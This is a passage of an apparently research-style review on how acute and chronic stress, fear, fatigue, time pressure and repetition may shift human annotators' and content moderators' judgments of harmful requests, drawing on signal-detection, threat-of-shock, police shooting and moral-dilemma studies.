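The finding that angry people are optimistic also depends on a statistical adjustment. In Lu and colleagues' data, people prone to anger tended to be prone to fear (r = 0.54), and the simple correlation between anger and optimism was slightly negative (r = −0.15). It turned positive only when the researchers held fear and happiness constant. An annotator's fear does not stay constant when she gets angry, so the adjusted correlation may be a poor guide to her labels.

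Experiments that induce emotions also give the theory mixed support. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022), a meta-analysis of 28 such experiments, found effects partly in line with the theory. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023), limited to financial choices, found that fear made people slightly more risk averse and that anger had no effect on average. The theory's prediction about fear has held up better than its prediction about anger.

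### Why stress and fear seem to work in opposite directions

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers collected the evidence. Of the 136 effects of fear, 84 were based on measures of people's existing fear or anxiety, and generally anxious people may be cautious for other reasons. Stress experiments, by contrast, assign people to a stressor. This difference in method cannot explain all of the contrast, because induced fear also made people more cautious.

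Studies of fear and stress also use different measures. Nearly half the effects of fear concern estimates of risk, whereas stress researchers have mostly measured gambling. The effect of stress comes mainly from games such as the Game of Dice Task, where it may reflect poor play. In Wake and colleagues' data, the three effects of fear from that game averaged 0.01.

Finally, a stressor need not produce fear. Someone who has just given a speech to expressionless judges may be embarrassed, angry or relieved that it is over. Yet research on stress and research on fear overlap. One experiment in the fear meta-analysis used the threat of social evaluation, which is also the main stressor in the mock job interview, and reported a correlation of 0.71 with caution. A single result proves little, but it shows that similar procedures can be labelled as either stress or fear and produce opposite results.

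*Stress Makes the Difference* examined social stress and social anxiety in the same participants, who estimated the risk of certain social encounters and the risk that such encounters would turn out badly. Stress lowered the first estimate and had no significant effect on the second. Socially anxious people also gave lower estimates for the encounters, but higher ones for bad outcomes. An annotator answers similar questions when she considers how likely a requester is to mean harm and what would follow if he did. Stress and anxiety might affect her answers differently, though nobody has established this for requests to an AI system.

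### Waiting for an electric shock

Experiments with the threat of shock can measure sensitivity and threshold separately. The experimenter attaches electrodes to the participant's arm and gives her a task that has nothing to do with shocks. A signal shows when a shock might come and when she is safe. Because each participant does the task in both conditions, lasting differences between people cannot explain the result.

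*Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, the experiment with the faint striped pattern, used the color of a dot to signal to its 52 participants whether a shock was possible. They received one on 15% of the threat trials. The experiment also varied how often the pattern had appeared in the preceding trials, to check that thresholds in this task could move. They did, with c at 0.53 after blocks in which the pattern was rare and 0.20 after blocks in which it was frequent. That difference of 0.33 is about as large as the example annotator's drop from 1.0 to 0.7. Threat lowered c by only 0.06 after the rare blocks and 0.02 after the frequent ones, differences that could easily be due to chance. It raised d′ from 1.55 to 1.66.

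Anxiety might matter more when people are looking for danger than when they are looking at a striped pattern. Silva, Garrido and Soares (2024), in *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues*, therefore had 71 people judge whether one person was behaving aggressively toward another. They first gave each participant shocks of increasing strength, starting at 2 milliamps, until the participant rated one "quite unpleasant" or the strength reached 6 milliamps. Each participant then completed alternating safe and threat blocks of 32 trials. In the threat blocks, the participant expected a random number of shocks and received two.

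Each trial began with the face of an observer, who either stayed neutral or looked frightened. After 1.3 seconds, two figures made of moving dots appeared. They acted out either an aggressive exchange or a harmless one, such as one figure asking the other to pick something up. The dots flickered to make the scene ambiguous. The participant pressed a key to say whether the exchange was aggressive, with at most a second to answer after the video ended.

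The threat raised people's average anxiety rating from 14 out of 100 in the safe blocks to 38 in the threat blocks. Silva and colleagues had expected this anxiety to raise sensitivity and lower the threshold, but it did neither. The data were about five times more likely if threat had no effect on sensitivity than if it had one. For the threshold, the ratio was nearly seven. Silva, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the use of visual predictions in social scenarios*, had also found no effect on either measure when 66 people looked for a second figure hidden among random dots.

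The observer's face did shift the threshold, with participants calling more scenes aggressive after a frightened face than after a neutral one. Both faces appeared equally often with each kind of scene, so they gave no information about whether a scene was aggressive. But participants had reason to trust the face because the experimenters had told them that the observer was reacting to the scene. By analogy, an annotator who sees a colleague's alarmed comment on a request might flag it more readily even if she is calm herself. This is conjecture, but other people's apparent fear could shift labels more than the annotator's own fear does.

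Silva and colleagues cite earlier experiments with contrary results. In some, the threat of shock made people more willing to report threatening stimuli, and in others it made people better at detecting them. *Perceptual Sensitivity and Response Bias in Social Anxiety* (2014) likewise found that more socially anxious students were more sensitive to mild anger in faces. Silva and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differed. First, their participants took about 2.5 seconds to answer, and anxiety may distort only the first second or so of perception. Second, an angry face threatens the person looking at it, whereas two strangers quarreling do not.

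### Police officers and the decision to shoot

Nieuwenhuys and colleagues (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, gave 36 police officers a video test in which suspects suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered unarmed. To create anxiety, the researchers switched on a cannon that could fire small plastic bullets at the officer. With the cannon on, the officers were more inclined to shoot and accidentally shot more of the surrendering suspects. Their shots were also less accurate, and they fired faster when the suspect was armed. Their eye movements appeared unaffected, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers acted more on their expectation of a threat than on what they saw.

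The cannon affected the officers' emotions, but if a quick shot could spare them the plastic bullet, it also made it worse to miss an armed suspect. Even an officer who felt no fear would then have had reason to shoot sooner. The experiment therefore shows how a real threat affects shooting decisions, but not how much of the effect is due to anxiety.

In *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, Li and Cui (2026) reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies and similarly concluded that stress may lead officers to expect threats and shoot before they have seen enough. The evidence is limited, since one of the studies comparing high and low anxiety had only seven participants.

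Akinola and Mendes (2012), in *Stress-induced cortisol facilitates threat-related decision making among police officers*, tested whether officers whose cortisol rose more under stress made different errors. They recruited 81 male officers and analyzed results from 73. Each officer acted as a supervisor dealing with an angry citizen while two evaluators watched without expression. The citizen, played by a Black actor, alleged that another officer had abused him because of his race. Immediately afterward, the officer played a computer game in which Black and white men appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone. He had 850 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot".

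Officers whose cortisol rose more were less likely to make the error of not shooting an armed man (r = −0.25). Their rate of shooting unarmed men did not differ significantly (r = −0.07). Cortisol was also associated with higher sensitivity, but only for Black targets. This pattern differs from that of the officers who faced the cannon, because the more reactive officers made fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other.

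This does not show that stress improved their decisions, because every officer went through the role play and there was no unstressed group for comparison. Akinola and Mendes also acknowledge that some unmeasured trait could cause both a strong cortisol response and vigilance.

The game's scoring also favored shooting. A correct shot earned 10 points and a failure to shoot an armed man lost 40, a difference of 50, while the difference between the right and wrong response to an unarmed man was only 25. With equal numbers of armed and unarmed targets, B is therefore 0.5. The officers' average error rates were 11% for armed men and 8% for unarmed ones, giving a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of about 0.09. The best c for those payoffs was about −0.26, so the officers as a group were more reluctant to shoot than was best for their scores. An officer in such a game can score better just by being more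 ready to see a gun.

Fear can also make this task harder without making people more willing to shoot. Wormwood, Lynn and colleagues (2016) had people from the community affected by the Boston Marathon bombings play a shooting game. Reminders that framed the attack negatively made participants worse at telling guns from other objects, especially participants whom the bombings had affected most, but did not appear to lower their threshold for shooting.

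### Which of these situations labeling resembles

| Experiment | People | Source of the threat | Judgment | Effect of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* | 52 | Random shocks | Was there a striped pattern? | Higher sensitivity, no detectable change in threshold |
| Silva and colleagues, aggressive scenes | 71 | Random shocks | Is this aggressive? | None found on either |
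| Silva and colleagues, hidden figures | 66 | Random shocks | Is there a second person? | None found on either |
| Nieuwenhuys and colleagues | 36 | Return fire from a cannon | Shoot or not | Lower threshold for shooting |

The volunteers' anxiety about shocks was incidental to their judgments, whereas the officers' fear was integral, since the suspect they were judging was also the apparent source of the bullets. Fear of something seems to distort judgments of that thing in particular. According to *What's the Risk?*, fearful people overestimate the chance of bad outcomes in general, but a specific fear best predicts how likely they think an encounter with the feared thing is to end badly. The researchers sorted people into high-fear and low-fear groups afterward, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. If the finding extends to labeling, an annotator who has lost money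 to a swindler would overrate the danger of questions about fraud while judging questions about drugs much as before, and this shift might not show up in an overall false alarm rate.

Integral fear does not always lead to caution, however. Wake and colleagues excluded integral fear from their meta-analysis, but they cite research on breast cancer screening, where fear can lead women to seek an examination or to avoid one. An annotator who finds a graphic request distressing might likewise flag it at once, or skim it to avoid the distress and miss the sentence that makes it dangerous.

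Another difference is that the officers had to act. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012), a suspect approached officers with either a plastic knife or a more threatening electrical one. The officers sometimes fired and sometimes only said when they would shoot. The electrical knife made them fire earlier but did not change when they said they would shoot or how they judged distance. Selecting a label is much more like saying when one would shoot than like actually shooting.

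But even a verbal judgment can reflect a preference for one answer. In *We prefer what we fear*, Haberkamp, Biafora and colleagues asked people afraid of spiders which of two pictures had appeared first. They found that a preference for choosing the feared picture can look like faster attention to it. Fear could bias an annotator's choice of label in the same way, without making the text look more dangerous to her.

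Time pressure may contribute, as Silva and colleagues suggest, but the experiments do not isolate it. The officers facing the cannon had to respond to suspects who appeared suddenly while also under physical threat. Annotators usually have at least several seconds, and a long request takes longer to read. If anxiety mainly distorts first impressions, it should matter most when annotators do not reread a short request that contains an alarming word, such as the question about killing a Python process.

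The consequences for the observer differ most. The volunteers received the same shocks whatever they answered, so calling more scenes aggressive could not protect them. According to error management theory, people should lean toward whichever error is less harmful. Moser and colleagues tested that theory in *Possessing potential weapons (still) heightens anger perception* (2025) and confirmed an earlier finding that people see more anger in someone who holds a potential weapon. Overestimating such a person's anger is usually less harmful than overlooking it.

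Ordinary labeling most resembles the experiment on aggressive scenes. The annotator decides whether something ambiguous is harmful, the people involved are strangers, and nothing on the screen can hurt her. If she is anxious about an unpaid bill, her label has no effect on the bill. The best inference from these experiments is therefore that incidental anxiety has little effect on her threshold for labeling something harmful. However, none of them tested annotators, and waiting a few minutes for a mild shock may not resemble weeks of worry.

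Her position is more like the officers' if her own labels can cause what she fears. If her supervisor warns that one more missed request will end her contract, flagging doubtful requests protects her, so she has reason to lower her threshold for flagging whether or not she feels anxious. Bad feedback on earlier labels could have a similar effect. To separate fear from incentives, a researcher would have to vary annotators' anxiety while keeping the penalties the same.

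The wording of the question may also affect how much fear influences an annotator's answer. Checking whether a text contains instructions for making a weapon resembles a detection task, in which anxiety has had little effect on the threshold. An annotator who has to predict what strangers will do with the text is estimating a risk, and frightened people tend to give higher estimates. If this inference is right, Ouyang and colleagues removed the kind of question that fear is most likely to influence when they stopped asking whether answers were "potentially harmful".

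## Moral judgment under stress

Some labels require a moral judgment as well as an estimate of danger, because an answer that helps most of the people who ask could help a few of them do harm. In laboratory experiments on moral dilemmas, people under acute stress were less willing to harm one person to save several. If a similar reluctance leads stressed annotators to prefer refusals, their labels would favor overrefusal. But the experiments are small, and studies of longer-lasting stress have had conflicting results.

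### Sacrificial dilemmas and the CNI model

In a sacrificial dilemma, the only way to save several people is to harm one. The best-known examples involve a runaway trolley about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, she can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice utilitarian, because it has the better outcome, and rejecting it deontological, because it follows a rule against killing. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push the man. Researchers call dilemmas like the footbridge personal, because the agent kills someone directly, and dilemmas like the side track impersonal.

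According to the dual-process theory of moral judgment, deontological answers come mainly from quick emotional reactions and utilitarian answers from slower reasoning. Stress provokes emotion and impairs working memory, so the theory predicts fewer utilitarian answers under stress.

But someone who won't push the man may believe that killing is wrong, may care little about the number of lives saved, or may dislike intervening whatever is at stake. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model to separate these motives. The model requires four versions of each dilemma. In two versions of one dilemma, a surgeon could kill a patient and use his organs to save others, which a moral norm forbids. In the other two, the surgeon could stop a colleague from doing this, which a norm requires. In each pair, acting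 does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other.

C is the probability that consequences decide a person's answer. If they do not, N is the probability that the norm decides it. If neither does, the person rejects the action with probability I, whatever the dilemma. An I above 0.5 is a general preference for inaction. If a = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), the probability of accepting the action is

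norm forbids it, more good than harm: C + a

norm forbids it, more harm than good: a

norm requires it, more good than harm: C + (1 − C)N + a

norm requires it, more harm than good: (1 − C)N + a

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, doubt that norms and inaction can be separated this way. The rule "first, do no harm" is deontological, and anyone who follows it will appear to prefer inaction. They also argue that the norm against killing a patient is much stronger than any norm to stop another surgeon. Reversing the dilemma therefore swaps action and inaction but also weakens the norm, so what looks like a preference for inaction may partly be respect for the stronger norm.

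### Experiments with acute stress

In *Stress alters personal moral decision making*, Youssef, Dookeeram and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 65 undergraduates to a mock interview with mental arithmetic or to a control condition, then gave them 30 dilemmas. The stressed students gave fewer utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas, but their answers to impersonal dilemmas and non-moral choices did not differ significantly from the control group's. In their systematic review *Moral judgment and hormones*, Freitas and Osório (2022) give a p-value of 0.02 for the difference in personal dilemmas, which would correspond to a d of about 0.6 in an ordinary comparison of two groups this size. Students with a larger cortisol response also gave fewer utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas (r = −0.27).

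Expecting a stressful event had a similar effect. Starcke, Ludwig and Brand (2012), in *Anticipatory stress interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, told half of their 50 students that they would have to give a speech after the dilemmas, though nobody had to. Among the 49 students they analyzed, the stressed group accepted 41.9% of the sacrifices and the control group 50.4%, again a d of about 0.6. The difference appeared in both personal and impersonal dilemmas.

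In *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations*, Li, Gao and Zhang (2022) used the same threat of a speech with 53 students in China. On average, the stressed group judged 2.88 of six sacrifices appropriate and the control group 4.15, a large difference (d = 0.89). The threat also raised anxiety scores from 35 to 52 on a 20-to-80 scale, so the experiment may be as much about anxiety as about stress. Using a method that preceded the CNI model, they estimated that stress strengthened deontological inclinations by 0.62 standard deviations. Utilitarian inclinations were 0.49 standard deviations weaker, but not significantly so (p = 0.07). They conclude that stress affects only deontological inclinations, but the two differences are too similar in size to support that.

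The clearest evidence on norms and inaction comes from *Deconfounding the effects of acute stress on abstract moral dilemma judgment* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021). The researchers randomly assigned 78 undergraduates to a stress or control group, gave them 24 dilemmas and fitted the CNI model to their answers. The stressed students were more sensitive to norms and had a stronger general preference for inaction.

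The results of these four experiments are more consistent than those of the gambling experiments, but the four had only 245 participants in total. With 26 or 27 people in each group, as in the 2022 experiment, a difference smaller than about d = 0.55 could not have been statistically significant. The published effects may therefore be exaggerated here too.

It is also unclear why stress has this effect. In Starcke and colleagues' study, stressed students took longer to answer than the others (7.1 seconds on average versus 5.3), which suggests that stress doesn't simply make people rely on quick reactions. Li, Gao and Zhang also cite an experiment with 1,413 people in which neither time pressure nor an additional mental task changed moral judgments.

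Li, Gao and Zhang attribute the effect to unpleasant feelings. Their stressed students found the dilemmas more unpleasant, and students who found them more unpleasant had stronger deontological inclinations. But *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the CNI model, reports that guilt increases sensitivity to norms, envy reduces it, and sadness and anger have no effect. If so, knowing that an annotator feels bad is not enough to predict her answers. Starcke and colleagues also tested whether expecting to justify one's answers could explain their result. In a follow-up with 64 people, those who expected to explain their answers to the investigator judged the dilemmas no differently from the rest.

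Studies of cortisol are inconsistent too. Freitas and Osório found 20 studies of hormones and moral judgment. Only six concerned cortisol, and these met between 29% and 45% of the items on a checklist of methodological quality. In Youssef and colleagues' experiment and one other, people with more cortisol made fewer utilitarian or altruistic choices in emotionally charged dilemmas. Another research group ran three studies using everyday conflicts between one's own interests and someone else's, and found that stressed people made more altruistic choices. Cortisol was associated with altruism among men in one of these studies, only among women in another, and not at all in the third. Even a consistent result would not predict an annotator's labels, because a more altruistic annotator might want to help the person asking or to protect a possible victim.

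### Stress over weeks and months

Researchers usually measure longer-lasting stress with the Perceived Stress Scale, ten questions about the past month that give a score from 0 to 40. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2018), in *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making*, gave the scale and 24 moral dilemmas to 197 students in China. Students with higher scores accepted slightly fewer sacrifices (r = −0.16). When the researchers split the sample at the median and fitted the CNI model, the more stressed half showed a stronger general preference for inaction (I), but the halves did not differ significantly in sensitivity to consequences (C) or to moral norms (N).

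Zou, Wu and Liu later estimated the inaction parameter, I, at 0.47 for the more stressed half of their sample and 0.41 for the other half (d = 0.44). With the whole sample's values of C = 0.131 and N = 0.145, these estimates imply that the chance of accepting a beneficial sacrifice is about 52% for the more stressed half and 57% for the other. Both values of I are below 0.5, so even the more stressed students leaned toward action.

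The result did not hold up when Zou, Wu and Liu (2025) reanalyzed the original data in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*. Students had rated each action from 1 to 6. When Zou, Wu and Liu reduced the ratings to yes or no, as Zhang and colleagues had done, more stressed students were slightly less inclined to act (r = −0.14). With the full ratings, the correlation was −0.10 and no longer significant.

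They then ran a preregistered replication with 208 adults in China, and the correlation was 0.11 in the opposite direction, also not significant. Its 95% interval, about −0.03 to 0.24, excludes the earlier −0.14. However, these adults averaged only 12.2 on the stress scale, compared with 26.5 for the original students, so the replication is weak evidence about people under heavy stress.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment*, found a different pattern in 337 American students, whose average stress score was 20.9. More stressed students were less sensitive to norms (r = −0.19) and more sensitive to consequences (r = 0.12), while their preference for inaction was unrelated to stress. Stress accounted for only about 4% of the variation in sensitivity to norms and 1% in sensitivity to consequences. The researchers suggest that prolonged stress may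 make people callous about harming others, or that the pandemic, during which they collected the data, changed how stress affects moral judgment.

A Russian survey of 311 people also found a shift toward utilitarian answers early in the pandemic. *Changes in moral decision-making during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Enikolopov, Medvedeva and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 2.84 utilitarian choices in personal dilemmas in March and April 2020 and 3.17 in May. Many things besides stress changed in those weeks, so the survey cannot show that stress caused the shift.

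None of these studies could show that chronic stress changes moral judgment, because the researchers did not assign participants to chronic stress. Someone who worries a great deal about doing wrong might both report more stress and reject more sacrifices. The associations also point in different directions, so they give no basis for predicting how months of stressful work would affect an annotator's labels.

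### From dilemmas to refusals

The argument that stress causes overrefusal therefore assumes that the stress is acute and that an annotator sees refusing as doing nothing. People often judge causing harm more harshly than allowing equal harm, a tendency called omission bias. Baron and Goodwin cite an experiment in which many people opposed a vaccine whose side effects would kill half as many people as the disease it prevented. Suppose an annotator judges a request about how much of a painkiller is dangerous for a toddler. An answer could help someone poison a child, and a refusal could leave a worried parent without urgent information. If the annotator sees only the answer as an action, she may give too little weight to the harm a refusal allows.

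The CNI model can show what stress would add to this. In this example, an annotator decides whether the assistant should answer, and refusing counts as inaction. The values are invented. When she is calm, C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.5. The table gives the probability that she chooses refusal.

| Policy and consequences of answering | Calm | I rises to 0.6 | N rises to 0.5 | Both rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
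| Policy forbids answering, more good than harm | 49.0% | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.0% |
| Policy forbids answering, more harm than good | 79.0% | 83.2% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Policy requires answering, more good than harm | 21.0% | 25.2% | 17.5% | 21.0% |
| Policy requires answering, more harm than good | 51.0% | 55.2% | 47.5% | 51.0% |

A stronger preference for inaction makes her refuse more requests of every kind, much as a lower threshold would. Giving more weight to norms makes her follow the policy more closely, so she refuses more of the requests it forbids and fewer of those it tells her to answer. If the policy is the standard of correctness, her sensitivity has improved. When both increase, as they did in the experiment with 78 undergraduates, the two effects happen to cancel for requests she should answer, so overrefusal does not change.

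That cancellation depends on her treating helpfulness as a norm as strong as the prohibitions. Baron and Goodwin's point about unequal norms suggests she may not, since a ban on helping someone build a weapon probably feels more binding than an instruction to be useful. Stress might then mainly strengthen the prohibitions. She could also mistakenly apply a prohibition to a harmless request, such as the question about killing a Python process, because it resembles a forbidden one. In both cases, giving norms more weight would increase overrefusal, but this is conjecture.

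Whether refusing counts as inaction depends on the task. If requests go through unless an annotator flags them, a preference for inaction would make her more permissive. If she has to label every item "harmful" or "harmless", neither label is obviously inaction. A researcher could test for this preference by changing which label is the default while keeping the requests the same.

A more basic objection is that responding to a dilemma is a different task from labeling a request. People use their own moral views to decide what they would do or find acceptable in a dilemma, but an annotator often has to decide only whether a written rule covers a request. She can label a request harmful because the policy forbids it, even if she would have answered it herself. Dilemmas are a better guide to her judgments when the policy requires her to weigh benefits against risks, or when she compares a cautious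 answer with a more useful one.

Answering a question also differs from the choice in the footbridge dilemma, where the agent kills an identifiable man to save others and his death is certain. Most requests for information have no identifiable victim, and any harm depends on what someone else later decides to do. That makes them more like impersonal dilemmas. Youssef and colleagues found no significant effect of stress in such dilemmas, though Starcke and colleagues found a moderate one (d = 0.40).

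Judging other people's wrongdoing is closer to labeling. In *Social threat indirectly increases moral condemnation via thwarting fundamental social needs* (Henderson and Schnall, 2021), 381 people played a game that included or excluded them, then judged wrongdoers' actions. Exclusion made people feel their social needs were threatened, and those who felt more threatened condemned the wrongdoers more severely, especially for causing harm. A second study with 428 people found the same indirect effect. An annotator who feels excluded by her colleagues might be harsher toward someone whose request seems malicious. But the participants knew what the wrongdoers had done, whereas she usually has to guess why someone is asking.

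## Repetition, fatigue, speed and audits in labeling work

People label slightly fewer tweets hateful toward the end of a batch, and repetition makes wrongdoing seem a little less wrong, so long shifts might make annotators more permissive. Telling people that they miss too much has a larger effect and makes them stricter, but the evidence for this comes from volunteers looking at mammograms. Nobody appears to have tested whether stress changes annotators' labels of harmful requests.

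### What the work does to workers

Content moderators decide whether posts on social media break a platform's rules. Researchers have studied them more than they have studied annotators who label requests to AI systems, but the jobs overlap. *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), an article from the human rights institute IHRB, describes both groups as handling immense volumes of violent and sexually explicit material, often in exploitative conditions.

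For *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 paid moderators from eight countries whose work included viewing images of child sexual abuse. They remembered the images involuntarily, sometimes during sex or around children. Some became suspicious of people in general. Many learned over their first few months to shut off their feelings, and one said that colleagues seemed to turn into robots.

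These reactions suggest opposite effects on labels. A desensitized moderator might need more shocking content before calling it harmful, while a hypervigilant one might see abuse in an innocent family photograph. Spence and colleagues quote a hate speech moderator from another study who began checking tattooed white men in the street for hate symbols. The interviews are evidence of harm to workers, but they did not test anyone's decisions, and a moderator who suffers badly can still label accurately. It is unclear how common serious harm is. In *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021) found no study that measured how many moderators have post-traumatic stress disorder, and they warn that people with symptoms may be overrepresented in interviews.

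Distress could also change a team's labels by driving some annotators out, even if no individual starts labeling differently. According to *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), toxic comments distressed annotators and reduced the time they were willing to work. Spence and colleagues suggest that moderators who cannot detach themselves may not last long in the job. If the people who find content most disturbing are also the most likely to call it harmful, the team will become more permissive as they leave. This is an inference, since neither study compared the labels of people who left with those of people who stayed.

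Annotators on different AI projects report very different amounts of distress. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), annotators rated the toxicity of text and, roughly every 2 hours and 45 minutes, answered a question about their well-being. Going by each person's most negative answer, 62% found the work harder on them than similar tasks without toxic language. For *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), people tried to make a chatbot break rules against harm or judged whether it had broken them. In one of these tasks, 13 of 209 people (6%) reported a worse effect than from similar work. Differences in the material may explain much of the gap, because most people in the second project's pilots thought they had seen no harmful language.

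Both teams collected well-being answers and harm labels from the same people but reported them separately. A third study, *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, gave volunteers a simulated moderation task, measured their emotions before and after, and asked about mistakes they thought they had made. The researchers did not report the answers about mistakes.

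No published experiment appears to have induced or measured stress in annotators and then compared their labels of harmful requests. Such an experiment would need distressed and calm annotators to judge the same requests. Correlating existing answers to well-being questions with labels would not be enough, because an annotator who happened to receive more toxic texts would probably feel worse and would also correctly label more texts toxic.

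### Speed

Content moderators often have very little time for each decision. For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), a news release about the study, gives their usual workload as about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or about 19 seconds per item without breaks. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), by the same researchers, reports that the platforms still expect at least 95% accuracy.

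Haste made moderators too lenient with some posts and too strict with others. One moderator could remove a post in two steps but needed four to make it less visible. She saved time by skipping posts that were due for reduced visibility, so posts such as impersonations stayed up until a colleague dealt with them. According to the University of Queensland, moderators on some platforms responded to the same difference in steps by removing posts that only needed to be less visible. Another moderator deleted every word that the software had highlighted, as her supervisor had instructed, without checking whether it was a joke.

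These cases suggest that hurried annotators favor whichever decision takes the least work. If an annotator has to choose a category and write a justification each time she labels a request harmful, time pressure should make her more permissive. If she can flag a long request as soon as she sees an alarming word, but has to read to the end to pass it, time pressure should produce more false alarms. Both predictions are inferences from interviews and a few observed work sessions, which did not measure error rates.

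### Later items in a batch

The most direct evidence that labels change during a session comes from *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed 44,550 annotations of 3,000 tweets by 908 people in the United States. The researchers randomly divided the tweets into 60 batches of 50 and put each batch in random order. Each person judged whether each tweet in one batch contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Fifteen people worked on each batch, three on each of five versions of the task, which differed in how the questions were arranged on the screen.

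People used both labels less often as they went through the batch. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled "offensive". At the start, people applied these labels about 31% and 59% of the time, averaged over the five versions. If apparent offensiveness is normally distributed across tweets, these drops mean the threshold for each label rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The change is small, but annotators often label far more than 50 items, and the study could not show whether the decline continues.

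The result is also less certain than its p-values, both below 0.001, suggest. All 15 people saw a given tweet in the same position, so only 60 different tweets appeared in each position. If milder tweets happened to fall late in the batches, all 15 people's labels would reflect it. The published standard errors match a calculation that treats all 44,550 annotations as independent. If the share of people who call a tweet hateful instead varied between tweets with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the hate speech trend would be about two and a half times as large, and the trend would no longer be significant. Beck and colleagues list the fixed order and a possible failure of randomization as limitations.

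If the decline is real, it has several possible explanations, and Beck and colleagues lean toward fatigue or boredom. Tired survey respondents often *satisfice*, settling for a good enough answer without considering all the options. But random clicking cannot explain the decline, because it would have moved both labels toward 50% and made hate speech labels more common. For fatigue to explain the decline, tired annotators would have to favor "no".

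Contrast is another possible explanation, since a rude tweet may seem harmless after several vile ones. But the mix of tweets was the same throughout, so the annotators' standard of comparison should have settled fairly early. The annotators may also have become desensitized or better at the task. Without correct labels for the tweets, nobody can tell whether the later annotations contained more misses or fewer false alarms.

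Other labeling projects also show signs of fatigue. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. At first they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average, and by the last batches 1.7 to 1.9 times. Two of the three also produced more runs of five or more identical labels, in the same batches where agreement between annotators fell fastest. The researchers interpret these runs as "autopilot". An annotator of requests who did the same would probably repeat the label she uses most, so where most requests are harmless, she would mainly miss more harmful ones. But attentive annotators can produce long runs too. If 10% of requests are harmful and arrive in random order, a perfectly attentive annotator will average more than five identical labels in a row.

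Fatigue may also reduce sensitivity. Annotators for *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of Bengali memes, reported that after 40 to 50 memes in a session they paid less attention and had more trouble telling where offensiveness began. The project limited their workload because of these self-reported effects.

### Desensitization and repeated wrongdoing

Becoming desensitized does not necessarily make people more permissive. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, had 2,622 Germans and Americans act as moderators for eight invented posts each. People rated the second to eighth posts as less hateful than the first but were more inclined to delete them. In signal detection terms, perceived harm fell, and the threshold for acting on it apparently fell further. In a separate comparison, people who had just judged the posts were about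 8 percentage points less likely to agree that people should be able to express deeply offensive opinions in public.

Eight posts are too few to tire anyone, so the experiment may mostly show how people adjust after seeing a first example. But it shows that a drop in emotional reaction is not enough to predict an annotator's labels. In this experiment, using annotators' ratings of how hateful the content seemed to predict how their labels would change would have given the wrong direction.

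Seeing the same wrongdoing again can make it seem less wrong. Effron, and later Pillai, Fazio and Effron, studied this *moral repetition effect*. *True and Moral by Repetition* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) describes two explanations for it. One is that a wrongful act provokes strong feelings at first, but these weaken each time a person encounters it, so less emotion informs the moral judgment. The other is that the act becomes familiar, and people may mistake this familiarity for a sign that it is common and therefore more acceptable.

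In their own experiment, 90 people read 20 positive stereotypes, such as "Women are nurturing". They then rated how wrong it would be to apply each of 40 stereotypes to a new member of the group. The average rating was 42.1 out of 100 for the stereotypes they had seen and 44.2 for new ones. The difference is small, and relying on a flattering stereotype is a much milder wrong than most of what annotators judge.

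An annotator would be most likely to show the moral repetition effect if she read the same request for a phishing email dozens of times with minor changes. In two versions of Beck and colleagues' task, people went through the same 50 tweets twice, once to judge whether each was offensive and once to judge whether it was hate speech. The published coefficients imply that people labeled about 54% of tweets offensive when that question came second and 59% when it came first. For hate speech, the figures were 32% and 33%. This pattern fits the moral repetition effect, but people on their second pass were also more tired and had just answered a different question.

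Repetition can make false claims seem true, even to professionals. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested 199 moderators, mostly from India and the Philippines. The moderators first rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, then judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The effect was about the same for true and false headlines, so repetition made moderators more likely to rate headlines as true without detectably changing how well they told true from false. Moderators enforcing a policy against misinformation would therefore miss more false claims.

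In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some judged the headlines' accuracy when they first saw them. This protected them from the effect of repetition on false headlines. Annotators also have to judge each item when they first see it, so they may have similar protection. It is an open question whether judging how *harmful* something is protects people from the moral repetition effect.

### When harmful requests are rare

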